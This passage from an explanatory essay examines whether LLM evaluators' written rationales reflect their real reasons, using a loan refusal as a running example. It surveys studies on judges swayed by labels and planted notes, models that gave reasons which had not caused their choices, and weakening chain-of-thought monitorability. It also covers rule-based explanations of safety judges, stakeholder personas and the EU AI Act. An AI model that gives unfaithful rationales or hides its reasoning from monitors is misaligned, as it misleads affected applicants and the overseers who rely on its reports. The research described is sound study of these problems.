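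With 100 pairs, a shift of five or six points could easily be chance, though one of 71 could not. Some of the labels may also be relevant. A scientific explanation from 2025 is more likely to be correct than one from 1950, and it is reasonable to trust an expert over an unknown source. That would justify the shift, but it would not justify leaving the label out of the rationale, since a model that relied on the date for good reason could have included it.

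The prompt's format may have encouraged omissions. It asked for the choice first and then a brief reason, and an LLM generates text in order, so the stated reason could not affect the choice. A brief reason also cannot include every small influence, but the date was not a small one where swapping the dates reversed most of the verdicts.

Picking the better story also differs considerably from refusing a loan. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies a similar method to hiring, university admissions and loan approval, with 2,500 synthetic applications for the loan task. It counts a factor as a hidden bias only if changing it shifts decisions by more than chance would explain and the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it.

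### Do newer models still follow labels?

Companies have since replaced most of the six models tested in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that tests of this kind exploit weaknesses that will disappear as models improve. If they are right, later models will pass these tests whether or not their rationales have become more faithful.

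The weakness was still present in November 2026. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested LLM judges that work as multi-step agents by inserting notes about the work under review. Asserting that a particular fault was present moved verdicts far more than asking the judge to check for it. The effect was largest when the note was attributed to a domain expert, and it grew as the wording went from "might" to "definitely". On four of the five datasets, a note asserting failure overturned more correct verdicts than a matching note asserting success. In a lending file, the equivalent would be a line from an earlier system describing the applicant as definitely high risk.

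Telling the model to ignore such material does not reliably work. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites Kapetanovic and colleagues, who found that judges' scores moved towards earlier scores in the metadata even when the judges were prompted to disregard them. It also cites Lee and colleagues, who found that judges often ignore a wrong reference answer. The size of the effect therefore depends on the task and on the form the information takes.

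These findings show that irrelevant material still influences recent evaluators' verdicts, so a faithful rationale would still need to report that influence. They do not establish how often recent rationales do so, and the zeros in the table above may not apply to recent evaluators.

### Rationales that follow the label

A label can also alter the rationale while the verdict stays the same. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, looked for this in five small open models, with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and a new collection of 1,000 summaries. For most of the tests, one LLM had written two paraphrases of the same content, so a judge had little to choose between. The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

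- no labels
- labels attributing one summary to an LLM and the other to an older kind of summarising program
- the same labels the wrong way round
- credible-looking badges that carried no information
- the wrong labels, followed by a correction once the judge had given its verdict

The researchers also took the cases in which wrong labels had left the verdict unchanged and checked whether the wording of the rationale was closer to what the label favoured. It was in about 43% of cases for Mistral-7B and 25–35% for Llama-3.1-8B, but in 10% or fewer for the other three models. For the two more susceptible models, the label influenced the stated reasons even though it had apparently not influenced the decision. In the loan example, the bank would refuse Ms Varga either way, but the grounds given in her letter would depend on a note somebody had put in the file.

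When the LLM judges were told that the labels had been wrong, they reversed their verdicts in 76–85% of cases, although the texts had not changed. Some of these reversals may have occurred because a model can easily treat any correction as a hint to reconsider.

Other figures in the study are harder to interpret. An index of how far verdicts moved towards the label was at its maximum for the true labels and near zero for the wrong ones, whereas judges that followed the labels should have scored high on both. The pattern would also arise if labels of any kind pushed the judges towards the same summary. Because the index is a ratio, it can reach its maximum when only a few verdicts have moved. The study also reports that explanations changed by 0.75–0.81 on a scale where unrelated texts would score about 0.5, which is strange for two explanations of the same verdict.

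Tapwal and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to tell the judges to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. This hardly reduced the reversals and made the judges more susceptible to padding. When the researchers lengthened one summary with redundant text, 48–70% of the rationales echoed the padding as if it were a merit, compared with 30–55% without that instruction.

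The other remedy worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the texts, and could not edit the notes afterwards. It then scored the summaries from the notes alone and ranked them by score. Reversals fell to 5–22%, and only 15–26% of rationales echoed the padding. Part of the improvement came from ties, which these judges declared for most pairs. Ties were correct for equivalent texts, but they also left fewer verdicts that a label could change. The study covers only summaries and gives no confidence intervals.

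The method is still sensible for a lender to try. If the evaluator has to quote the parts of Ms Varga's file that bear on each criterion before it gives a risk label, its reasons can at least affect the label. Her surname could still influence the notes, so the lender would have to swap the surname and compare the notes as well.

### Supplying what was missing

One of the stated reasons for refusing Ms Varga, that she did not document her explanation, can be tested more directly by adding the missing document. The bank could put a letter from her former employer in the file and run it again. If the refusal stands but the stated reason changes, the missing document was probably not the real reason.

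In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) ran a test of this type on small open models. The models chose between candidates with short profiles, for example to answer which film's director died later, and then had to name a candidate they had rejected and say what its profile lacked. Rastogi added a sentence supplying the missing fact and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place.

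In one of three sets of trials, the missing fact moved the choice to the rival clearly more often than the irrelevant sentence did, with odds about three and a half times as high. The other two sets did not confirm this. The clearest result was that an irrelevant sentence moved the choice more when it was in the rejected rival's profile than when it was in the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned. A bank that reran Ms Varga's file with the employer's letter would therefore also need a control, such as an irrelevant letter of the same length, to avoid mistaking the effect of adding any document for the effect of adding the employer's letter.

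About 32% of the specific complaints in Rastogi's study were false, because the profile contained the fact that the model had described as missing. Someone who has read the profile can catch such an error without running an experiment.

### The reasoning a model writes before it answers

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can therefore influence the answer, and it may be better evidence of a model's real reasons than an explanation given afterwards.

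Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested both parts of this idea on DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-8B. They wrote 50 requests with highly predictable answers. For example, when asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, the models included Einstein more than 99% of the time. The researchers then inserted a sentence with a reason to leave Einstein out into the chain of thought, as though the model had written it. In the extreme version the reason was hatred of humans, and in the plausible version it was that pseudoscientific groups had misused his name. They ran each request 100 times per model and condition, collecting 45,000 answers.

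The planted sentences changed the models' answers, so the chain of thought did influence them. Under the extreme version, the expected item appeared in only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's answers and about 8% of each Qwen model's. Under the plausible version, it appeared in 44% of answers from DeepSeek-R1, 7% from Qwen3-235B and 14% from Qwen3-8B.

The researchers then asked the models why they had left the item out. An answer counted as disclosure if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. After the extreme version, the disclosure rate was 5% for DeepSeek-R1, 18% for Qwen3-235B and 1% for Qwen3-8B. After the plausible version, it was 35%, 71% and 14%, respectively. In the other answers, the models gave reasons that had not influenced the omission, such as a wish to represent diverse fields.

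One passage in the paper restricts this question to answers that had changed, but another applies it to all 30,000 answers with a planted sentence. If the models also had to explain omissions that had not happened, the disclosure rates are too low, especially for DeepSeek-R1, which kept the item more often. That could not explain Qwen3-8B's disclosure rate of 1%. Planting a sentence is artificial, and developers train models not to express hatred of humans, so the extreme version probably exaggerates the problem. The plausible version is closer to what might happen in a bank.

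Suppose Ms Varga writes to the bank a week later to ask why it refused her, and the bank passes her question to the same model. The model will generate a new explanation, which on this evidence may have little to do with the reasoning that preceded its decision. The bank would do better to keep the original chain of thought.

Even a model's original written reasoning may become less informative. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two indicators of how well people can oversee a model by reading its reasoning: how much the model can do without writing any reasoning, and how far it can control what its written reasoning contains. Models could do more without written reasoning as the underlying models became better at predicting text, and with some changes of architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models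 could increase control over the written reasoning. OpenAI calls the indicators imperfect but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that models that predict text better do more unwritten reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

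A model's ability to reason without writing its reasoning down may matter sooner for risk evaluation than for harder work. A model that can solve a difficult problem this way can presumably also decide on a two-page loan file. It could then produce a tidy chain of thought about arrears almost regardless of what caused its decision.

The bank may not have access to the chain of thought. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed vendors' documentation in May, OpenAI gives its customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the raw text, and some of Anthropic's models omit the reasoning by default. Anthropic's summaries are written by a model, which can also leave something out. The developers do not publish enough for a customer to judge how faithful the reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators, including faithfulness,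 and finds that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind discloses all four. A bank that runs an open model on its own machines can read the raw reasoning, but it still has to establish whether that reasoning is faithful.

### Evidence that rationales are informative

Mayne and colleagues provide the best evidence on the other side. They assume that a faithful explanation should help a reader predict what the model will do with similar cases. If the bank's evaluator really refused Ms Varga because of her short time in the job, someone who has read its rationale should be better at guessing its verdict on a similar applicant with ten years in the job.

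They measure how much an explanation helps by comparing prediction accuracy with and without it:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

NSG stands for normalized simulatability gain. If predictors guess right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, they have gained 9 points of a possible 30, so the NSG is 30%. An explanation that makes predictions worse has a negative NSG.

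The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and models from the Gemini 3 family, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. The cases covered topics such as heart disease, income, employee resignations and moral dilemmas, and most came from real datasets. Five models, some of them among the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved these predictions, with an NSG between 11% and 37%. They also helped more than another model's explanations of the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. So the models' explanations of their own answers contained some information that an outsider could not have inferred from the case and the answer.

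This is hard to reconcile with the view that rationales are pure invention, and the models are much newer than those in the label-swapping study. But even the best explanations corrected only about a third of the wrong predictions. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. If a similar rate applied to 10,000 refusal letters, several hundred people would receive a misleading explanation and could not tell from the letter that it was misleading.

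A rationale can also score well on this measure while omitting a factor that matters to one applicant. If arrears decide most cases and a surname decides a few, a rationale that mentions only arrears will predict most verdicts correctly. The measure is suitable for choosing between evaluators, but it cannot settle Ms Varga's complaint.

### Judging the argument and not its cause

A serious reply to all this evidence is that the evaluator's rationale is an argument for refusing the loan, and if that argument holds up, it doesn't matter what happened inside the model. Courts' written judgments are treated in a similar way. A judge may have had a hunch about the result and worked out the reasons afterwards, but an appeal court will mostly ask whether the facts and the law support the decision. Ms Varga or an ombudsman can likewise check the rationale's premises against her file and its logic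 against the bank's policy.

The reply fits the distinction between explaining what caused a decision and justifying it, and accountability requires justification. It also explains why people accept a loan officer's reasons even though she has limited insight into her own motives. And it would make an LLM evaluator preferable to a scoring model, since a score comes with no argument for an ombudsman to assess.

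Discrimination cases pose a problem for this reply. Suppose the bank's policy leaves arrears like Ms Varga's to the evaluator's discretion. The evaluator refuses her application on the grounds that recent arrears outweigh an undocumented explanation. It approves an otherwise identical application with a local surname on the grounds that the applicant has explained the arrears and paid on time since. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither contains a false statement. An ombudsman who read only the refusal would have no reason to overturn it. But Ms Varga would have received the loan under another name, and that is her complaint. Under laws against direct discrimination, liability generally depends on why a person was treated worse, so the availability of a good reason is no defence.

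Mayne and colleagues found something similar in GPT-5.2. The model had to choose between letting a vehicle continue, which would kill four men, and making it swerve, which would kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of "not taking active measures" when the numbers are equal, which many philosophers would take seriously. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, so the principle does not explain the model's choices. Claude Opus 4.5 responded in much the same way.

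This is only one case and may not be typical. In the income task, Mayne and colleagues found that changes in education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, while changes in sex, race or age made no difference. They think most unfaithfulness comes from the difficulty of putting complicated reasoning into words rather than from hidden social bias. But Turpin and colleagues did find hidden stereotyping in earlier models, according to *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026). On questions designed to detect stereotypes, the models often justified a stereotyped answer without mentioning the feature that had influenced it.

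The comparison with courts also supports the reply less than it seems to. Courts do consider what caused a decision, and a party who can show that a judge was biased may get the decision set aside, however good the written judgment is. Lawyers will also cite a judgment in later cases, and the court that issued it must then follow its own reasoning or explain why not. Nothing comparable requires an LLM evaluator to follow the rationale it wrote for Ms Varga when it processes the next file.

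A defender of the reply could also require the bank to apply its stated reasons to everyone. In the surname case, the bank would then have to approve both applicants or refuse both. But to check that it was meeting this requirement, the bank would have to compare similar applicants or rerun the file with a different surname, which is the faithfulness test the reply was supposed to make unnecessary.

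The reply succeeds where a person takes over the decision. If a loan officer treats the model's rationale as a proposal, checks it against the file, and refuses the loan for reasons she is prepared to defend, those are her reasons and an ombudsman can question her about them. The reply also works reasonably well where the rules leave little discretion. For example, a moderator can verify from a post itself whether it contains a working recipe for a poison, without knowing what made the model flag it.

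In a discretionary case, the loan officer also has to deal with a rationale that argues only for refusal, when an LLM can argue competently for either side. Before looking at the evaluator's verdict, she could have it write the best case for lending to Ms Varga as well. If she finds the two arguments equally convincing, the stated reasons do not explain the refusal, and the bank still has to find out what does.

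## Summarising how an LLM evaluates risk, stakeholder by stakeholder

The bank could collect thousands of the evaluator's verdicts and search for rules that reproduce them, such as "refuse if there are recent arrears and no documents". Researchers call such rules a global explanation because they describe how the evaluator decides cases in general, while a local explanation accounts for one verdict. A good global explanation can still be wrong about Ms Varga, as can a rationale that predicts most verdicts.

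Gajcin and colleagues at IBM Research combine many local explanations into a global one. They tested their method on LLM judges that label text as harmful or harmless, a simpler task than assessing a loan.

### Explaining one verdict with CLoVE

CLoVE (Contrastive Local Verifiable Explanations) explains one verdict at a time. In the fish-cooking example, it explains why a judge wrongly labelled a cook's question as harmful.

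1. A separate LLM, the generator, argues for each possible label and condenses its arguments into short concepts. For "harmful" these include cutting off heads and distressing imagery, and for "harmless" a culinary context and a genuine inquiry.
2. LIME finds the words that pushed the judge towards each label: "cut off" for harmful, "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. An LLM acting as verifier compares the concepts with those words and discards any concept that the words do not support.
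4. The remaining concepts form the explanation: harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry.

The DESPITE part is probably the more useful half, because it shows whoever wrote the criterion which exception is missing. They could then add one for cooking.

The paper describes the concepts as "causally sufficient to flip the outcome", but the procedure does not test this. LIME provides causal evidence for the words, but the only evidence for the concepts is that an LLM matched them to those words. "Distressing imagery" fits "cut off", but so would "use of a knife". One could test which mattered by giving the judge a prompt about cutting the tops off carrots. If the judge still labelled it "harmful", distressing imagery was probably not the reason.

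The generator is also a different model from the judge, because many judges of this type can output only a label. Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations of their own answers were more informative than another model's explanations of those answers, so CLoVE's explanations may be less informative than ones the judge wrote itself.

### Combining the explanations with GloVE

GloVE (Global Verifiable Explanations) starts with the concepts from many CLoVE explanations and links those that occurred together. It then merges similar concepts in rounds. In each round, it picks a cluster of concepts that support the same label, and an LLM suggests several names for the cluster. A program called FactReasoner estimates how likely each concept is to imply each name. GloVE keeps the name that the most concepts imply and merges only those concepts.

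For example, "cutting off heads" and "stabbing" might become "physical violence", while "distressing imagery" would stay separate, because an image can be distressing without being violent. The links carry over to the merged concept, so at the end GloVE can extract rules such as "harmful IF physical violence DESPITE culinary context".

Merging makes the rules shorter but also vaguer. Gajcin and colleagues prove a lower bound on how well the final concepts follow from the original ones, and each round multiplies this bound by FactReasoner's threshold. If the threshold were 0.9, ten rounds would reduce the bound to about a third of its starting value. In a lender's rules, merging "postponed payment" into "missed payment" would hide the error in Ms Varga's file. FactReasoner should prevent that merger, since a postponed payment does not imply a missed one.

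### How well the rules match the judge

Fidelity is the share of texts that the rules and the judge label the same way. Gajcin and colleagues measured it for two judges, Granite Guardian and LlamaGuard, on seven datasets of harmful and harmless text. They compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that fits a decision tree to the influential words.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian, GloVE | Granite Guardian, GELPE | LlamaGuard, GloVE | LlamaGuard, GELPE |
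|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

GloVE was clearly better than GELPE for Granite Guardian. For LlamaGuard, GELPE equalled or beat GloVE on six of the seven datasets, but on two of those six, XSTest and OpenAIMod, it missed most of the "harmful" verdicts.

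The highest figures are also the easiest to achieve, because HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests. The single rule "everything is harmful" would match any judge that recognises them as harmful. XSTest is harder because it includes innocent questions that sound dangerous, like the one about the fish. The rules matched the judge on 60% or 74% of XSTest prompts, compared with about half for a coin toss. The rules are least reliable on borderline cases, which are the ones people are most likely to dispute.

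Small differences in the table mean little, because scores can change between runs. When Gajcin and colleagues ran GloVE again to test what FactReasoner contributed, its fidelity for Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod was 0.74 instead of 0.83. The second experiment also showed that FactReasoner's checking step can matter a great deal. Without it, fidelity on AgentHarm fell from 0.88 to 0.05, though the effect for LlamaGuard was mixed.

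The paper counts the rules' robustness to rewording as a strength. When the researchers pasted unrelated text around 100 OpenAIMod items, Granite Guardian's accuracy fell by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. This might make the rules a better filter than the judge, but they became a worse explanation of it, because the judge's behaviour changed and the rules did not reflect that change.

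Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether people could use the rules. They gave GloVE's rules to one group of co-workers and GELPE's to another, 18 people in all, and asked everyone to predict the judge's labels for ten XSTest prompts. The GloVE group was right 60% of the time and the GELPE group 58%, which is not a significant difference. The GloVE group rated its explanations slightly more useful (p = 0.04), but one such result among several ratings could easily be due to chance. Every participant received an explanation, so the study cannot show whether either set of rules helped. Even someone who applied GloVE's rules perfectly would have disagreed with the judge on at least a quarter of XSTest prompts. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the explanations.

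### What fidelity leaves open

Fidelity measures how closely the rules match the judge's labels, so rules that copy a bad judge score well. If the judge labels questions about preparing fish as harmful, rules with perfect fidelity must do the same. This helps someone looking for the judge's faults, but 98% fidelity does not show that the judge is right.

Rules can also match the verdicts without reflecting the judge's reasons. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) showed how a company could exploit this. The researchers trained a model on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Among the people whose results the company would have to explain, the shares of men and women predicted to earn that much differed by 13 percentage points. The researchers then searched for short lists of rules that rarely contradicted the model but treated men and women more equally.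 The list they chose agreed with the model in 90.8% of cases and had a gap of 5.8 points. Gender was the second most important factor in the model and the least important in the list.

A company could show this list to a court and truthfully report its fidelity as over 90%. For every rejected woman they examined, Aïvodji and colleagues could also use the method to find rules that gave her the same result as the model but treated men and women with similar records equally. Checking them on new people may not reveal that the rules are misleading, because in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), such rules also held for people outside the group for which the researchers had made them.

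Even an honest explanation can match a model's verdicts less closely for some groups than for others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity separately for different groups, using data on income, bar exams, intensive care and reoffending. For disadvantaged groups, it was up to 21% lower than the average. An overall average can hide this gap. If the rules summarising a lender's model match its verdicts for 95% of 900 applicants and 60% of the other 100, overall fidelity is still 91.5%.

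Balagopalan and colleagues also prove a result that suggests a way to check the rules. If one subtracts the model's prediction from the rules' prediction for each person and averages the differences within each group, the gap between the two averages equals the amount by which the rules misstate the model's disparity. In the census example, the rules shrank the disparity from 13 points to 5.8. Assuming both disparities favoured men, the rules' errors must raise women's predictions relative to men's by 7.2 points on average. Finding those errors requires the model's outputs and each person's sex as well as the rules.

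GloVE is not designed to make an unfair judge look fair, and no evidence suggests that it does, but its fidelity scores, which are single figures for whole datasets, could not rule this out. A bank that used such rules to describe its evaluator would have to report fidelity by group. It would also still have to change the surname in a file and rerun it, as it would when checking a written rationale.

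### Adding stakeholders

In *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025), an LLM evaluates an AI system instead of a text or a borrower. The paper examines whether the LLM finds different risks depending on which stakeholder it considers, and uses GloVE to explain the differences.

The verdicts come from Risk Atlas Nexus, an open-source toolkit from IBM that accompanies the company's catalogue of AI risks. According to *AI Risk Atlas* (2025), the toolkit also supports other well-known catalogues and lets organisations add their own risks and questionnaires. A user describes what a system is for, and an LLM infers which risks in the catalogue apply. According to *GAF-Guard* (2025), the toolkit can also recommend tests and ways to reduce the risks. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), whose own catalogue is part of the toolkit, describes IBM's framework as among the most operationally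 serious. According to the same paper, IBM sorts risks by stages such as input and output while regulators sort them by type of harm, which makes the two harder to match.

Yadav and colleagues chose a medical assistant that determines whether someone needs surgery, an autonomous vehicle, and a fraud detector that blocks customers' transactions. For each system, GPT-4o listed nine stakeholders: three kinds of user, three groups the system affects directly and three it affects indirectly. The researchers call these personas, but each is only a name inserted into a sentence, such as "surgeons using" the medical assistant, or the medical assistant "that impacts" patients. The LLM then looks for risks in the use that the sentence describes.

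Because LLMs are sensitive to phrasing, the researchers reworded each sentence in six ways. A stakeholder's final risks are those that appear for every wording that yields any risks. The researchers label as "not a risk" for that stakeholder any other risk found for the system, under any wording and for any stakeholder.

Here is an invented example with two stakeholders of the fraud detector and four wordings.

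| Wording | Customers | Fraud analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | data bias, unexplainable output | data bias, unexplainable output |
| 2 | data bias, unexplainable output | data bias, unexplainable output |
| 3 | data bias | data bias, unexplainable output |
| 4 | none | data bias, unexplainable output, harmful output |
| Final set | data bias | data bias, unexplainable output |

Wording 4 is excluded for customers because it yielded nothing. Unexplainable output appeared under two of the other three wordings, so it becomes "not a risk" for customers. It is a risk for analysts, and Yadav and colleagues call this difference a conflict. Harmful output appeared once, for analysts, and ends up as "not a risk" for both groups, which counts as agreement.

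A risk is in conflict if the labels for any two stakeholders differ. With nine stakeholders there are 36 pairs, and one odd result is enough. The study found the following:

| System | Stakeholders | Risks | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (67%) |
| Medical diagnosis | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |
| Autonomous vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |

Fraud detection has only eight stakeholders because the researchers dropped the ninth, which produced no risks under any wording. If they had treated this result as a view that nothing was risky, the number of conflicts would have stayed the same or risen.

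To explain a conflict, GloVE produces rules for each stakeholder, and software compares the IF part of one stakeholder's rule with the DESPITE part of the other's. For example, under one rule a harmful output might not be a risk if a person reviews the decision, while under the other it is a risk despite human review. The comparison is made in both directions, and the conflict score is the higher of the two similarities in meaning. This is a sensible way to find what a disagreement is about. However, the paper gives no fidelity figures for these rules, so it is unclear how well they describe the verdicts they are supposed to explain.

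### Disagreement or unstable wording?

The strict rule can turn small variations in output into conflicts. Suppose all nine stakeholders have the same perspective, and each wording has a 98% chance of yielding a particular risk. The chance that the risk appears under all six wordings is 0.98⁶, or 89%, for one stakeholder and 34% for all nine. The rule would therefore produce a conflict about two times in three, even though the stakeholders' perspectives don't differ. Assuming that the wordings vary independently exaggerates the effect, but the effect exists without that assumption.

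Unstable output can also look like agreement. If each wording had only a 30% chance of yielding a risk, almost no stakeholder would keep it, and they would appear to agree that it was not a risk. Most labels in the study were "not a risk", which Yadav and colleagues attribute partly to their strict rule. The low rate of conflict in medical diagnosis could therefore mean either that the stakeholders' risks are similar or that few of the 47 risks appeared consistently across wordings for any stakeholder.

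Some rewordings also changed the meaning. In the original sentence about surgeons, the AI determines whether someone needs surgery. One of the six versions reads "using an ai medical diagnosis assistant, surgeons determine if someone needs surgery". Because surgeons now decide, the LLM might reasonably omit the risk of relying too much on the machine, and the strict rule would then remove that risk from the surgeons' final set.

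Yadav and colleagues defend the rule as a way to avoid "brittle, prompt-specific risks", and say that users can choose a looser one. This is a good reason to trust the risks that remain, since one that appears under every wording is unlikely to be an accident of phrasing. But it is a weaker reason to label everything else "not a risk", because a risk that appears under five of six wordings is uncertain and could have been reported as such. They could also have run the same stakeholder twice, with two sets of rewordings, and counted the conflicts between the two runs. Only conflicts between stakeholders beyond that number would be evidence that the stakeholder made a difference.

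### Do personas resemble the people they stand for?

The study presents its method as a step towards human-centred governance, but its authors did not consult any surgeons, patients or bank customers. They acknowledge that synthetic stakeholders may not capture the complexity of real situations, and suggest adding feedback from real ones. Without that feedback, the method might still be useful if the personas answered roughly as real people would.

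When LLMs simulate people, their average answers sometimes match those of real people. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) compared simulated and human experts' estimates of the probabilities in a model of ransomware attacks. The simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, gave 37 LLMs the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had them fill in the same workplace questionnaires as the employees. Switching the role in a profile between manager and non-manager moved the answers by 0.49 standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46 between these groups. This supports Yadav and colleagues' assumption that a role can shift an LLM's answers in a realistic direction.

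Predicting a particular person is much harder. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, checked personas against later answers from the people they represented in a long-running Dutch survey. On one set of questions, GPT-5.4 matched 48% of the answers with no information about the person, 51% with 34 background facts, and 53% when it also had a summary of the person's earlier answers and the most relevant of those answers. The personas in *Who Sees the Risk?* have only a role. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026), which tested two small models on American survey data, found that adding demographic details did not consistently improve the overall match and sometimes made it noticeably worse for small groups.

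Personas are weakest at reproducing disagreement, which the conflict study was designed to measure. The simulated ransomware experts differed from one another less than the human experts did. Jia and colleagues found that personas did worst on questions that divide people and on people whose answers are unusual. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, surveyed six security professionals and had older LLMs, including GPT-4o, answer as each of them. The professionals often contradicted one another, while the personas tended towards moderate answers and general good practice. Six people are too few to settle much, but the result is consistent with the other findings. Personas may therefore understate real conflicts while the strict rule produces false ones, so a figure such as 20 out of 30 could be too high or too low.

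Some groups also have more to lose when an LLM imitates them poorly. In *Large language models that replace human participants*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected answers from 3,200 people, some speaking as members of a group and others imitating a group they did not belong to. On several questions, LLMs playing non-binary people and people with impaired vision answered more like the outsiders than like the members. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 focused on being unable to see the crowds at the border. The models date from 2023 and newer ones may do better, but Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text, which often mentions a group without being written by its members.

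The most direct evidence about risks comes from *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026), which compared risks that LLM stakeholders raised about companion chatbots with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops. Only 108 of the practitioners' risks (44%) matched any from the LLM systems. The practitioners all used such chatbots, but they were not a representative sample of the people the chatbots affect, so the comparison does not show how many risks other users would have added.

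The simulated risks gave people a more useful starting point than the practitioners' risks. Zhou and colleagues asked 11 teams of young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, to work out what could go wrong. Teams that began with the LLM stakeholders' risks found 21.1 risks on average, and teams that began with the practitioners' risks found 15.6. The extra risks were all indirect consequences. With so few teams, the size of the difference is uncertain, and a longer list is not always better. Zhou and colleagues warn that organisations must not submit simulated output to auditors or regulators in place of evidence from real stakeholders.

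Another option is to start with people's judgements and use the LLM to extend them. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) aligned a model with ratings of 234 harm scenarios by members of the public. It then tested whether the model agreed more with some demographic groups than with others and found no significant difference, though with only six or seven raters per scenario it might have missed one. The test was possible because the study had human ratings to compare with the model's, which *Who Sees the Risk?* lacks.

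As Zhou and colleagues suggest, a bank could use personas to generate a list of possible problems with its evaluator, then discuss the list with people it has refused loans. Ms Varga could tell the bank that lenders sometimes record a postponed payment as a missed one. A persona described just as "loan applicants" might raise the same problem, but only if the problem is common enough for people to have written about it.

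## What regulators need from an explanation

If lenders often record postponed payments as missed ones, Ms Varga's loan refusal is a clue to a larger problem, which a regulator can investigate. A regulator seldom decides whether one applicant should get a loan. It asks whether the bank's evaluator meets the rules across all the cases it handles, and who is accountable if it does not.

### Why one explained case cannot settle it

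Suppose the banking supervisor asks about Ms Varga, and the bank replies that the evaluator counted two missed payments, one of which was a postponement. This explanation is faithful and anyone can check it, but it reveals only one error. The supervisor still does not know whether a clerk mistyped one entry or the software turns every postponement into a missed payment, which would call for very different responses.

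A single case can still refute a general claim. If the bank had assured the supervisor that it never counts postponed payments, her file would disprove this. Supporting such a claim takes many cases, chosen at random. If the supervisor checks 300 random refusals and doesn't find the error, it can be about 95% confident that the error affects fewer than 1% of refusals. At a bank that refuses 50,000 people a year, the error could still affect several hundred of them.

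Some faults do not appear in any individual explanation. For example, a bank's evaluator might refuse 80 of 1,000 applicants with local surnames and 160 of 1,000 with foreign ones, when all 2,000 would have repaid. Each refusal might come with a sensible reason, such as arrears or job history, and the regulator would see only by comparing the totals that the bank wrongly refuses one group twice as often. These error rates are hard to measure because a bank does not find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can estimate them by checking how those people repaid other lenders, or by lending to a few applicants it would narrowly have refused and seeing whether they repay. The regulator therefore needs to know both the error rates and how the bank estimated them.

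A regulator also needs facts that error rates don't include, such as what the bank built the system to do, which data it used, what it already knew about the system's limits, and which employee could have stopped the system.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that normally count as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, deciding on public benefits, and hiring or managing workers. Content moderation is not on the list, so these duties do not apply to an LLM that removes posts, even at large scale.

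For high-risk systems, the Act spreads the regulator's evidence over several records:

| What the regulator wants to know | Record | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system for, and what did its builders optimise? | Technical documentation, with the main design choices and the reasons for them | Article 11, Annex IV |
| Which data did they use? | Origin, selection and labelling of the data | Article 10, Annex IV |
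| How often is it wrong, and for whom? | Test reports, known limits, accuracy for particular groups | Article 13, Annex IV |
| What did it do in use? | Automatic logs | Articles 12, 19 and 26 |
| Who can overrule it? | Oversight measures and the staff assigned to them | Articles 14 and 26 |
| Whose rights could it harm? | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Article 27 |

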